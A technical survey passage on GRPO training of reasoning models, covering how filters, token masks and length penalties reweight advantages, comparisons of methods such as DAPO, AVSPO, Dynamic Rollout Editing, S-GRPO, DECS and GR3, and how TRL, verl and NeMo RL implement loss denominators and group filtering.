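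With three added zeros, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 28.9% under GRPO to 30.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, but fell from 38.7% to 35.9% for Qwen3-4B. All other numbers of zeros tested on Qwen3-4B also lowered its accuracy. A tail filter might do better because it selects which correct rollouts to reinforce.

Zeroing the rewards removes the useful comparison between right and wrong answers that the second group would normally give. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes the same loss of signal when a trainer gives every rollout zero because it can't verify the answer.

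With the late filter, this group still contributes to the update, but only through negative advantages. *GRPODropout* (2026) analyses responses with zero advantage in an idealised update where total probability must stay at 1. Their probabilities all change by the same factor, however similar they are to the responses in the loss. In this group, the probability lost by the wrong answers would therefore go to flagged solutions and to unsampled responses, whether right or wrong. In the first group, zero-and-drop would lower the probability of all responses with zero advantage.

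### Which values the silence test should use

A trainer can identify groups that provide no learning signal by checking the raw correctness rewards, the rewards after filtering, or the advantages that reach the loss. Each check misclassifies different groups.

| Test | Groups it loses | Groups it wrongly keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | all-correct groups in which zeroed rewards create a difference | mixed groups whose correct rollouts all have zeroed rewards |
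| Filtered rewards | under a late filter, groups with equal filtered rewards but nonzero advantages | under a late filter, all-correct groups with some flags; under any filter, groups whose useful tokens are all masked |
| Advantages reaching the loss | none that have a reward gradient | groups with only positive or only negative advantages |

The mistakes in the first two rows mostly arise when the test and the advantages use different rewards. *FC-SWE* (2026), a method for training software agents, avoids this by excluding unused entries from the reward statistics, the silence check and the loss.

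Other recipes filter groups on one measure and compute advantages from another. Gan and colleagues filter on correctness alone, then compute advantages from rewards that include a length penalty. Kakkar and colleagues filter on whether the query returned the right result, but compute advantages from seven reward terms. They added the smaller terms partly to create reward differences in groups where the results were all right or all wrong, but as they describe the procedure, the filter discards those groups before advantages are computed.

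The opposite mistake is to keep groups whose reward differences are meaningless. As a control, *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on robot training, replaced its quality score with random numbers, and groups with identical outcomes then usually passed the test for reward differences. A length penalty can have a similar effect. If one of eight correct rollouts receives a small penalty, the group passes a test applied to the penalised rewards.

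Software settings can hide this choice. nano-verl lets the user check groups for differences in accuracy, score or one of several sequence rewards, while NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes keeping groups whose rewards have a nonzero standard deviation. If another filter sets some rewards to zero, which groups are kept can depend on whether that filter runs before or after the check.

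One advantage of the raw-reward test is that it limits the shift towards easy prompts, because it discards the easy prompt's all-correct groups. In the example with half the correct rollouts flagged, useful groups make up 56% of those sampled for the easy prompt and 57% for the hard one, compared with 99% and 57% if the trainer tests the filtered rewards. However, the raw-reward test keeps 83% of the hard prompt's groups, and 26 of those 83 percentage points are groups with no rewarded rollout left, which waste places in the batch.

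I would therefore keep a group only if its raw rewards are mixed and at least one unmasked token has a nonzero advantage. The first condition removes the pressure against tails in groups where every rollout is correct. A trainer who wants that pressure can drop this condition, but should then expect easy prompts to take a larger share of the update. Neither condition removes one-sided groups, so a late filter must also check that both positive and negative advantages remain.

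A token mask leaves the rewards unchanged, so it never makes all of a group's advantages zero. It can still remove the group's policy loss if it covers every token. With *DAPO*'s overlong filter, for example, this happens when all eight rollouts hit the length limit, even if the verifier accepts some of their answers and the rewards are mixed. If a mask fully covers the correct rollouts but not the incorrect ones, only negative advantages remain. The trainer can detect both cases only by checking the advantages after applying the mask.

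### Dropping, resampling or repairing silent groups

When all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, a trainer can drop the group and accept a smaller batch, resample until the batch is full, or modify the group so that it has nonzero advantages. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 500 problems and three runs per method. AVSPO, the paper's own method, takes the third approach.

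| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Generated samples used | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.3% | 65.0% | 100% | 1.0× |
| Drop | 66.2% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 1.0× |
| Resample (DAPO) | 65.8% | 68.3% | 54.4% | 1.8× |
| Repair (AVSPO) | 69.7% | 74.1% | 100% | 1.0× |

The 100% for GRPO includes groups without reward differences, so it doesn't measure the share of useful samples. Resampling scored only 1.2 points higher on MATH than dropping those groups, and it required 80% more generation. The GSM8K results are harder to trust because the model scored 86.3% on that test before this training, and every method in the table lowered its score by at least 16 points.

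When the share of groups with identical rewards in a batch exceeds a threshold, AVSPO adds made-up rewards to the statistics of those groups. The added rewards have no text, so they affect the loss only through the mean and standard deviation. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, the added rewards are lower than 1 and every real rollout gets a positive advantage, which is +0.35 with a single added reward. If all eight are wrong, the added rewards are slightly above 0 and every real rollout gets a negative advantage, which is −0.35 with a single added reward.

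This amounts to judging the rollouts against an outside standard instead of against each other. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) does this directly by giving every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1. Such updates raise accuracy on average, because they make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. But when all rollouts in a group get the same reward, the updates to what they have in common don't cancel out. Yang and colleagues got mixed results from adding zeros, which is a reason for caution, though they didn't test AVSPO itself.

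Yang and colleagues had more success by asking the model to write wrong solutions for problems it always solved, and putting two of them in each group of eight. This raised average accuracy to 31.5% for the smaller model and 41.2% for the larger one. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution also restored the reward difference, but it lowered the larger model's accuracy to 33.4%, so the content of the wrong rollouts evidently matters. Yang and colleagues developed this repair method too, so both comparisons come from researchers with an interest in the result.

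*Train Less, Learn More* combines resampling with an adjusted success rate in a method called AERO. It first generates eight rollouts per prompt. If all eight fail, it generates two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. If all the rollouts in a group still have the same reward, it replaces the observed success rate $c/n$ with $(c+1)/(n+2)$, so eight successes out of eight count as 90% and the advantages aren't zero. It trains on an average of about 4.6 rollouts per prompt, compared with 16 for GRPO.

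In the paper that introduced it, AERO roughly halved computation per step. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 34.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which could be chance, and from 46.9% to 48.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Every method generated the same number of rollouts, so most of the saving comes from updating on fewer of them. For the same reason, DAPO took less time per step than GRPO in this comparison (26 minutes against 34), while He and colleagues report it as 1.8 times as computationally demanding. With a fixed generation budget, discarding groups without reward differences saves update time, but refilling the batch requires extra generation.

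Some methods try to avoid groups without reward differences before generating them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to predict each prompt's success rate and keeps prompts between 20% and 80%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method reached 39.4% average accuracy in 530 GPU hours, compared with 37.9% in 528 hours for GRPO and 39.8% in 905 hours for DAPO. Replacing DAPO's dynamic sampling with the predictor gave 40.3% in 530 hours. But if a tail filter halved the success rates that the predictor learns from, the hard prompt above would fall to 10% and be excluded, while the easy one would fall to 45% and be included. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026), which also selects prompts likely to give mixed groups, counts every generated response toward the compute used, including those it never trains on, which is the fairest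 basis for comparing these methods.

*MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, compared GRPO with DAPO only to choose between them. Only 15.75% of GRPO's groups had no reward differences. DAPO improved the two correlation measures by 0.006 and 0.008, but generated 1.87 times as many rollouts and took about 40% longer per epoch, so the final system uses GRPO. Replacing those groups should take only 1.19 times as many rollouts, so many of the extra rollouts probably came from how the trainer generated replacements, for example in whole batches.

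For a run with a tail filter, the best starting point is to drop groups whose rewards are all equal, and to resample if the batches become too small. Repairing these groups needs more care, because the filter itself may have removed the reward differences. For example, if a group of eight has four correct rollouts and all four are flagged, zeroing their rewards makes the group look like eight failures. AVSPO would then give the correct rollouts the same negative advantage as the wrong ones, unless the trainer still excludes flagged rollouts from the loss.

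## Editing, cutting or penalising the tail instead of masking it

A token mask withholds credit from the tail but does not reward the model for stopping at the answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) models reasoning as a series of decisions and proves that when the reward depends only on the final answer, no finite expected stopping time is optimal. Any remedy therefore has to make the reward depend on length. Some methods do this by ranking a rollout below a shortened copy of itself, others by lowering the reward of tail tokens or of long rollouts. Group normalisation can strongly amplify even a small preference for brevity.

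### Dynamic Rollout Editing

In June 2026, Wei and colleagues introduced Dynamic Rollout Editing, which puts a long rollout and a shortened copy in the same group and gives the copy the higher score. It samples four rollouts per prompt and processes each one as follows:

1. Starting from the first correct prefix, it looks for a safe boundary, using the closing test described earlier.
2. It cuts the reasoning after the boundary and adds the closing that states the answer.
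3. The model writes its response again from the shortened reasoning, and a verifier checks the answer.
4. If the answer is correct, the edited copy joins the group. If any step fails, an unchanged copy of the original joins instead.

The group now has eight members. Accepted edits score 1, other correct rollouts score 0, and failures score −1. The trainer then normalises these scores as in GRPO.

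Rollouts 1, 2, 5 and 6 from the example group illustrate a prompt of medium difficulty. Two are correct with long tails, and two are wrong. After editing, the group has two scores of 1, two of 0 and four of −1, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The table compares this group with an easier one in which all four originals are correct.

| Member of the group | Four correct, all edited | Two correct and edited, two wrong |
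|---|---|---|
| Accepted edit | +1 | +1.51 |
| Correct original | −1 | +0.30 |
| Failure or its copy | none | −0.90 |

A correct original scores 0, so its advantage is negative only if the group's mean is positive, which requires more accepted edits than failures. A wrong rollout without an acceptable edit counts as two failures, because its copy fails too. If every correct original gets an accepted edit, more than two thirds of the originals must be correct for the mean to be positive. When three out of four are correct, each correct original gets an advantage of −0.16.

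In the training runs, the procedure accepted edits for 87.2% of sampled rollouts, so the condition probably held in most groups. It would fail mainly on hard prompts, where the method still gives the edits more credit but also gives the long originals positive credit.

The method also changes which prompts the model learns from. A group with four correct originals would have zero advantages in ordinary GRPO, but here its advantages are as large as those of an evenly split group. Hard prompts lose some signal, because four samples are less likely than eight to include a correct one. At a 5% success rate, 81% of groups with four originals would contain no correct original, compared with 66% of groups with eight.

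### Why the prefix gets the mask

An original and its edit contain the same solution, so in the all-correct group the solution's tokens would get an advantage of +1 in the edit and −1 in the original. Wei and colleagues therefore mask the shared prefix in the original and leave its tail in the loss, which is the reverse of a tail mask. The model still trains on the prefix in the edit.

In the mixed group, the correct original has an advantage of +0.30, and with its prefix masked, the update reinforces only its tail. This works against the edit, but the edit has a much larger effect on the decision to stop. Suppose again that the model stops at token 400 with probability 1/4, and treat the edit's closing as a single stop token. Ignoring the loss denominator, the edit raises the stop token's logit by 1.51 × 0.75 = 1.13, and the original lowers it by 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.08. The net increase of about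 1.06 is close to the increase of 1 in the all-correct group, where both rollouts raise the logit.

The edit provides no alternative further into the tail. The +0.30 there makes the model's usual style of checking slightly more likely, and this change can affect other contexts because the weights are shared.

A negative advantage on the tail also penalises the token that ends the original rollout's reasoning. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the advantage is negative, lowering the final token's probability reduces the GRPO loss, and calls this sufficient to encourage longer responses. That is too strong as a general claim, since the update also changes the probability of every earlier token. But in an all-correct group, every edit stops near the answer, so no edit gives the model an example of stopping late in a tail. Rollouts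 that continue past the boundary could therefore become longer even while the average length falls.

Removing the prefix mask caused the largest drop in reasoning before the first correct answer, and accuracy later declined. Wei and colleagues attribute this to negative credit reaching the prefix. A more specific explanation may lie in their loss denominator, which divides each rollout's loss by its number of kept tokens. An edit is shorter than its original, so in the all-correct group the prefix would keep positive credit overall even without the mask.

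The amount is roughly 1 minus the prefix's share of the original rollout. A solution that takes up 20% of its rollout would keep 0.8, and one that takes up 80% would keep 0.2. Training would then favour short solutions with long tails over long solutions with short tails, which fits the drop in reasoning before the answer. The evidence comes from training curves on selected AIME 2024 samples, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

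### Training on inserted text

Because the edited ending is off-policy, the model may have given the inserted closing a very low probability. Ordinary clipping then stops the model from learning it almost immediately. With the upper limit of 1.28 that Wei and colleagues use for their baselines, a token that starts at a probability of 0.0001 gets no further increase from the update once its probability passes 0.000128.

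Their replacement, GClip, computes the same clipped loss but lets the gradient through. If the probability ratio $\rho$ is above the upper limit $u$ and the advantage is positive, the gradient of the token's term in the objective is

$$\hat A\,\frac{u}{\rho}\,\nabla_\theta\rho \;=\; \hat A\,u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

The second form follows because $\nabla\rho = \rho\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. With GClip's limit of 1.1, the token keeps receiving 1.1 times its ordinary gradient, however far its probability has risen. Tokens with negative advantages likewise keep receiving a gradient that lowers their probability after $\rho$ falls below the lower limit of 0.9. When Wei and colleagues went back to ordinary clipping, reasoning length fell more slowly.

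The drawback is that clipping no longer limits how far the policy can move on one batch, and Wei and colleagues also use no KL penalty in their runs. They therefore describe the objective as a way to train a preference rather than an unbiased policy gradient, and they claim no formal guarantee that updates stay small.

### Results on three Qwen3 models

Wei and colleagues trained three reasoning models on DAPO-Math-17k and tested them on three years of AIME problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The table gives accuracy and number of reasoning tokens, both averaged over the five benchmarks.

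| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dynamic Rollout Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 71.8%, 17,407 | 71.5%, 16,739 | 72.3%, 12,545 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.6%, 13,609 | 63.2%, 13,365 | 63.9%, 10,572 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 80.8%, 14,572 | 78.7%, 13,238 | 79.8%, 10,979 |

The edited runs used 72% to 78% of the original models' reasoning tokens. Accuracy rose slightly on the two smaller models and fell by one point on the largest, where every trained variant lost accuracy. The savings carried over less well to programming, where the models used 83% to 92% of their original tokens. On selected AIME 2024 samples, most of the reduction came after the first correct answer, as intended.

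The comparison of lengths is less even than it looks, because the checkpoint for Dynamic Rollout Editing had to meet a length target. Wei and colleagues chose the first checkpoint whose average reasoning on validation problems was shorter than the original model's average distance to the first correct answer. They normally reported the other methods at step 100, whatever their length. The accuracy results are more informative, because the checkpoint was not selected for accuracy.

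GRPO sampled eight complete rollouts per prompt, while Dynamic Rollout Editing sampled four, then generated trial closings and new responses for its copies. Equal group sizes therefore don't guarantee equal generation time or equally varied solutions.

### Cutting one rollout at several points

*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) builds its whole group from one rollout. It generates a complete response, cuts the reasoning at randomly chosen positions, and at each cut adds an instruction to stop thinking and answer. The earliest correct answer gets a reward of 1, the next correct one 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Wrong answers get 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

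Suppose the trainer cuts rollout 1 at tokens 200, 400, 800 and 1,200 and also keeps the full version.

| Reasoning ends at | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | wrong | 0 | −0.375 |
| 400 | correct | 1 | +0.625 |
| 800 | correct | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| 1,200 | correct | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2,000 | correct | 0.125 | −0.25 |

The full rollout gets a negative advantage even though it is correct. All five versions share the first 200 tokens, so those tokens would get no net credit with a constant denominator. S-GRPO divides by each version's own length, which makes the net credit slightly negative here because the failed version is the shortest. Training on this group mainly teaches the model where to stop, and little about how to start a solution. This fits Dai, Yang and Si's recommendation to use S-GRPO as the last stage of training.

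The original paper reports 35% to 61% fewer tokens across four models, with higher accuracy on all four. Wei and colleagues could not reproduce these results. On AIME 2024, the original experiment cut Qwen3-8B's output from 15,326 tokens to 8,810 and raised accuracy from 74.1% to 77.3%. In their rerun, reasoning grew from 13,988 tokens to 16,133 and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.2%.

The two teams trained on different problems. Some of the reruns collapsed before step 100, and for those Wei and colleagues reported the last checkpoint before the collapse. A rerun by the developers of a competing method isn't decisive, but in another 2025 paper, two of S-GRPO's three authors also list S-GRPO among methods whose training tends to collapse early. The method therefore seems sensitive to its set-up.

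### Penalising tokens after the answer

A trainer can also leave the rollout intact and give its tail a lower reward than its solution. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Data Scheduling*, do this in a method called DECS. A small model finds the first part of the reasoning that contains the correct answer. In a correct rollout, tokens up to that point and tokens in the final response earn 1.1. Later reasoning tokens earn

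$$1.0 - 0.1\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $L$ is the rollout's length and $L_{\max}$ the maximum. Every token in a wrong rollout earns 0. DECS then normalises each token position separately across the group, and a correct rollout that has already ended counts as earning 1.1 there.

Jiang and colleagues write that redundant tokens would consistently receive negative advantages. This is true of the first redundant tokens when every rollout is correct, but not in general. In the example group, if the maximum is 2,000 tokens, rollouts 1 to 3 earn 0.9 at token 1,000, rollout 4 has ended and counts as 1.1, and the wrong rollouts earn 0. The mean is 0.475, so the tail tokens still get an advantage of +0.89, compared with +1 in ordinary GRPO. In a group of 16, a tail token can't get a negative advantage if three or more rollouts are wrong.

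In DECS, the training signal against tails therefore comes almost entirely from easy prompts. Its second component controls the share of easy prompts in each batch, raising it as redundancy falls. Removing this control lowered accuracy noticeably, while removing the token-level rewards left nearly 25% of the overthinking tokens in place.

DECS improved accuracy over the starting model, but by less than plain GRPO, which trains for accuracy alone. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, DECS cut the average response length across seven benchmarks from 9,340 tokens to 4,000 and raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.8%. Plain GRPO reached 49.2% with 6,814 tokens. On the 7-billion-parameter version, DECS scored 62.5% and GRPO 63.9%.

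Jiang and colleagues also argue that penalties on whole responses can't train a model to stop at the answer, because in short rollouts the first redundant token may still get positive credit. That argument is inconclusive, because a rollout that stops at that point gets an even higher reward, and raising the probability of stopping lowers the probability of continuing. Suppose four correct rollouts reach token 400, where the model stops with probability 1/4, and one stops while three continue to token 2,000. With any penalty proportional to length, the normalised advantages are +1.73 for the rollout that stops and −0.58 for each of the others, and all four raise the probability of stopping. The case for token-level penalties is therefore that they are more precise with few samples, since a whole-response penalty also falls on the solution.

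*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) combines a separate loss for inefficient segments with a length penalty in the reward. It relies on a trained model to find the first correct step, so its results depend on how accurately that model locates it.

### How normalisation changes a length penalty

The most common approach lowers the reward of a correct rollout as it gets longer. Suppose correct rollout $i$ earns $1-c_i$ and wrong rollouts earn 0. If a share $p$ of the group is correct and the average penalty among correct rollouts is $\bar c$, then before division by $\sigma$ the advantage is

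$$R_i-\mu \;=\; (1-p)(1-\bar c)\;-\;(c_i-\bar c)$$

The first term rewards correctness, and the second penalises rollouts longer than the average correct one. When the penalty is larger than the reward, a correct rollout gets a negative advantage.

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six rollouts, three of them correct. The correct ones have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and a published length penalty reduces their rewards to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The incorrect ones get 0, so the group mean is 0.255. The longest correct rollout falls below that mean, and its advantage drops from +1 to −0.18. (The paper gives −0.17 because it uses the sample standard deviation.) Before division by the standard deviation, this advantage is 0.255 for being correct (the correct rollouts' mean reward of 0.51 minus the group mean) minus 0.31 for length (0.51 minus the rollout's own reward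 of 0.20).

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that incorrect rollouts exaggerate the length penalty on correct ones because their zero rewards lower the baseline. The formula suggests a different reading, because before division by $\sigma$, the advantages of two correct rollouts always differ by the difference in their penalties, however many incorrect rollouts are in the group. A length penalty shrinks the credit for being correct from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-\bar c)$, but adding incorrect rollouts lowers $p$, which makes a correct rollout less likely to get a negative advantage.

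The penalty becomes a serious problem when nearly every rollout is correct. At $p = 1$ the first term disappears, and every rollout with an above-average penalty gets a negative advantage. Dividing by $\sigma$ then cancels the penalty's scale, so if the penalty is proportional to length, a coefficient a hundred times smaller gives exactly the same advantages. On prompts the model always solves, length alone determines the advantages, with as much weight as correctness has on other prompts.

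An experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou et al., 2026) fits this account. Ordinary GRPO scored 87.2% on MATH-500, a set of mostly moderate competition problems. Adding a length penalty reduced this to 60.5% with a coefficient of 0.2, and to 76.0% even with a coefficient of 0.01. Accuracy on the much harder AIME 2024 stayed at about 41% in all three runs. Group normalisation is probably not the only cause, because the penalty was also scaled by how much lengths varied within the group, which gives small length differences more weight on easy prompts.

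Penalising the length of wrong answers creates the same problem in groups that are all wrong. The shortest failure gets a positive advantage, so the model learns to fail quickly. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) identifies this as one route to training collapse. As the lengths approach each other, the advantage's sensitivity to small differences grows without limit, so a single token can decide which of two failures gets +1 and which gets −1. The paper describes the advantage itself as growing without limit, but a normalised advantage can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$.

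A negative advantage on a correct rollout is not necessarily an error. A different baseline would change its sign without changing the expected update. If a shorter rollout uses the same solution, the shorter rollout's positive advantage offsets the negative one. The harm is greater when the long rollout uses a different solution, perhaps one that the model will need on harder problems. Li, Chen and colleagues call these negative advantages the root cause of accuracy loss, but the extra weight that normalisation gives to length on easy prompts seems at least as important a cause.

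### Keeping the penalty under control

*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained locator to find the first sentence that contains the answer and penalises only the reasoning after it, so a long derivation that stops promptly at the answer is not penalised. The paper reports outputs 53% and 57% shorter on two models, with higher accuracy. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the part after the first stable answer took up 39.8% of the reasoning in correct rollouts and 42.5% in wrong ones. The locator picked exactly the right sentence 66.4% of the time, though most of its misses were small.

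DRPO, the method from Li, Chen and colleagues, compares lengths only among correct rollouts. It gives shorter ones more weight, but every correct rollout keeps a positive weight. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it shortened answers to grade-school problems by 77% with a 1.1% loss in performance. The closest competing method shortened them by 68% with a 4.3% loss.

GRPO-λ (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025, *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*) ranks the groups in each batch by accuracy and applies the length penalty only to the top 20%. Without this restriction, Qwen3-8B's accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. By the end of training, its outputs had shrunk to a tenth of their original length, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks had dropped from 81.9% to 68.5%. After the same number of steps, GRPO-λ reached 83.4% with outputs about half as long as the original model's.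 An earlier checkpoint of the unrestricted run scored 81.9% with outputs nearly as short as GRPO-λ's, so much of the benefit came from avoiding the later drop in accuracy.

GR3, from Li, Lou and colleagues, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the rollout's length $T_i$ and the group's average length $\bar T$:

$$\tilde R_i = \frac{R_i}{1+\alpha\,T_i/\bar T}$$

A wrong rollout still earns 0, so the model can't make up for a wrong answer by being brief. The trainer picks the largest $\alpha$ for which a correct rollout of average length almost never scores below the group mean, which gave 0.33 for mathematics. In the example group, the long solutions (rollouts 1 to 3) would keep most of their credit, with advantages of +0.86, while rollout 4 would get +1.37 and the wrong rollouts −0.99.

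Li, Lou and colleagues prove that in an all-correct group, a rollout of average length gets a below-average reward for any value of $\alpha$, unless all the lengths are equal. GR3 therefore discards these groups. This loses no accuracy signal, because without the length penalty their rollouts would all have the same reward and so zero advantage. On a 7-billion-parameter model, GR3 scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench it scored slightly lower than GRPO, at 41.6% against 42.4%.

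GRPO-λ penalises the most accurate groups, while GR3 discards groups that are entirely correct. The training data may explain why both worked despite this apparent conflict. For GRPO-λ, Dai, Liu and Si chose problems that the model had solved in two to six of eight attempts. Even at a 75% success rate, only 1% of groups of 16 would be entirely correct, so GRPO-λ would rarely have encountered such groups at first. On easier data, it might need GR3's filter as well.

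The other length-based rewards in these comparisons gave uneven results. Wei and colleagues tested the reward from Kimi k1.5, an earlier reasoning model, and found that it shortened reasoning by only 2% to 6%. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried the same reward, training collapsed. Lee and colleagues gave short correct responses a bonus, which left GRPO's average accuracy almost unchanged but lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 61.8% to 58.5%. In ProFIL's control run, a length penalty shortened the text, but tails became more common.

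Dropping the division by $\sigma$ deals with the amplification more directly than choosing a smaller penalty coefficient. Without the division, halving the penalty in an all-correct group halves every advantage. Dropping it also helps with lone survivors.

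## Checking a run for unintended reweighting

A mask or filter can change how much each rollout counts while the usual training curves look healthy. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For that symptom, Verma first checks the separate reward components and the model's behaviour. If the recipe masks or filters anything, we should also check the advantages and token weights. We can catch many errors in them before training starts by running one known group through the code.

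### A unit test with the example group

The test doesn't need a language model. It uses eight lists of dummy tokens with the same lengths as the rollouts in the example group. It gives rollouts 1 to 4 a reward of 1 and the others 0, and marks token 400 as the commitment point in the correct ones. It then passes the group through the run's own filter, normalisation and loss code, and prints each rollout's advantage and each token's weight.

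The software can easily compute a token's weight on the first update as the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the token's log-probability. Every probability ratio is 1 at that point, so this value equals the token's advantage divided by the denominator. It includes the effect of every mask and filter between the reward and the update, so checking it is more reliable than reading the settings.

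These are the advantages to expect when the filter flags rollouts 1 to 3:

| Treatment | Rollout 4 | Each wrong rollout | Each flagged rollout | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +0.94 | −0.94 | +0.94 | 0 |
| Early filter | +1.79 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Late filter | +0.94 | −0.94 | 0 | −2.81 |
| Zero-and-drop | +2.47 | −0.35 | 0 | +1.06 |
| Zero-and-keep | +2.47 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |

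The values are slightly smaller than the ones worked out earlier because two common libraries, TRL and verl, compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator. A printed value of 0.94 instead of 1 is therefore correct for an unfiltered group.

The same calculation helps in judging a published method. If a paper doesn't explain how flagged rollouts enter the statistics, rollout 4's advantage could be anything from +0.94 to +2.47, and a reader would have to check the code to see how the method handles them.

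Testing one group in one piece can miss some reweighting, because trainers often split a batch into micro-batches to save memory and then add up the gradients. In May 2026, the TRL contributor kashif reported in *Match the Liger dapo/cispo/vespo normalizer to the non-Liger path* that TRL's ordinary code and its optional Liger code divided the default loss differently. The ordinary code divided by the token count of the whole generation batch, while the Liger code divided by each micro-batch's token count and then by the number of micro-batches.

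If the tails are masked and the trainer puts rollouts 1 to 4 in one micro-batch and 5 to 8 in another, the ordinary code divides every remaining token's advantage by 9,600. The Liger code divides by 3,200 in the correct rollouts and 16,000 in the wrong ones. This fivefold difference comes only from how the trainer split the batch. The two versions give the same result with a single micro-batch, so the test should use at least two micro-batches of unequal length.

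It should also include a group with only one rollout left. As of July 2026, verl's code sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 for such a group, so the rollout's raw reward becomes its advantage, which is +1 if the rollout is correct.

A token mask can change the advantages if the recipe uses an estimator other than plain GRPO. Some of verl's alternatives, including GDPO, end by rescaling the advantages to zero mean and unit variance over the unmasked tokens. If a batch held only the example group, masking the tails would move the correct rollouts from +1.12 to +2.24 and the wrong ones from −0.89 to −0.45. Another of verl's estimators multiplies the rewards by the mask before summing them. If the reward sits on the last token and the mask covers that token, a correct rollout would count as a failure.

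### What TRL, verl and NeMo RL do

The answers below come from Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* (TRL's trainer source as of April 2026), the verl code from July 2026, and the July 2026 function reference for *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* in NVIDIA's NeMo RL library. The answer for verl's dynamic sampling comes from the DAPO recipe in nano-verl's documentation.

| Question | TRL | verl | NeMo RL |
|---|---|---|---|
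| Do masked tokens count in the denominator? | By default, tokens of masked truncated rollouts do; tokens masked through `env_mask` don't | Not in `token-mean` mode, unless the caller supplies its own count | The reference leaves this open |
| Do truncated rollouts enter the group statistics? | Yes, even if the loss masks them | Yes, unless another step removes them first | The reference leaves this open |
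| Which reward does the dynamic-sampling test read? | None; TRL only logs the share of silent groups | The measure the user picks, accuracy in the example | The standard deviation of each prompt's rewards |

In TRL, the effect of a tail mask depends on where the user applies it. `env_mask` is meant for tool output. If it also covers the tails, the default denominator falls from 14,400 to 9,600 in the example group, and every remaining token gets 50% more weight. The logged average length also falls from 1,800 tokens to 1,200, although the model wrote the same text. If the mask instead multiplies the token losses, as TRL's option for training only on high-entropy tokens does, the denominator and the logged length don't change.

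The loss denominator is best checked in the code, because documentation can misdescribe it. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, from around TRL version 1.6.0, describes the default denominator as the number of active tokens, but the April code counts them before it masks truncated rollouts. verl's *best practices* recommends `token-mean` as matching both DAPO and Dr. GRPO, although Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. verl has a separate mode for dividing by a constant, but unless the user sets the constant, it divides by the padded width of the batch, which can vary from step to step.

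verl's modes that average over rollouts have a similar trap. They skip rollouts with no unmasked tokens, unless the caller supplies a batch size. Dropping rollouts 1 to 3 can therefore change the divisor from eight to five and give each remaining rollout 60% more weight.

TRL also has a rollout filter that users may not know about. When vLLM, a separate fast-generation program, produces the rollouts, its token probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's. By default, TRL multiplies the per-token ratios of the two across each rollout and drops the rollout from the loss if the product exceeds 3. This is a late filter, because the trainer applies it after computing the advantages. Long rollouts are more likely to exceed the limit. With independent errors of about 2% per token, the filter would drop roughly 0.2% of 400-token rollouts and 5% of 2,000-token ones.

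It is unclear whether NeMo RL applies the length penalty before computing the standard deviation that dynamic sampling uses to filter groups. NVIDIA's example configuration turns on both dynamic sampling and the penalty. One can check the order by feeding in a group of eight correct rollouts, one of them long enough to be penalised, and seeing whether dynamic sampling keeps the group.

It also helps to record exact versions. verl moved its recipes to a separate repository in January 2026, so the version number of the main library no longer identifies the code that ran.

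### What to log

| Quantity | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| Sum of advantages in each group, after all filters | One-sided updates from a late filter or from zero-and-drop |
| Total positive and negative token weight | A mask or denominator that shifts the balance between correct and wrong rollouts |
| Survivors per group, with rewarded ones counted separately | Lone survivors and groups left with only failures |
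| Largest advantage in the batch | A single rollout dominating its group, or an extra multiplier |
| Share of silent groups, by difficulty | Training that drifts towards easy prompts |
| Length before and after the commitment point, for kept and dropped rollouts | Shorter solutions instead of shorter tails, or boundaries that move too early |

TRL can save a table of completions, rewards and advantages at every logging step, which covers much of this check. But it records the advantages before the loss applies any mask. If a later filter unbalanced the update, the saved advantages would still sum to zero, so the trainer should also log the sum after the last mask.

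If the standard deviation is computed with $G-1$ as the divisor, the largest possible advantage is $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, or 2.47 for eight rollouts and 3.75 for sixteen. A larger value means that the trainer normalised with statistics from other rollouts or multiplied the advantages afterwards. If advantages often equal this maximum, many groups have only one surviving rollout.

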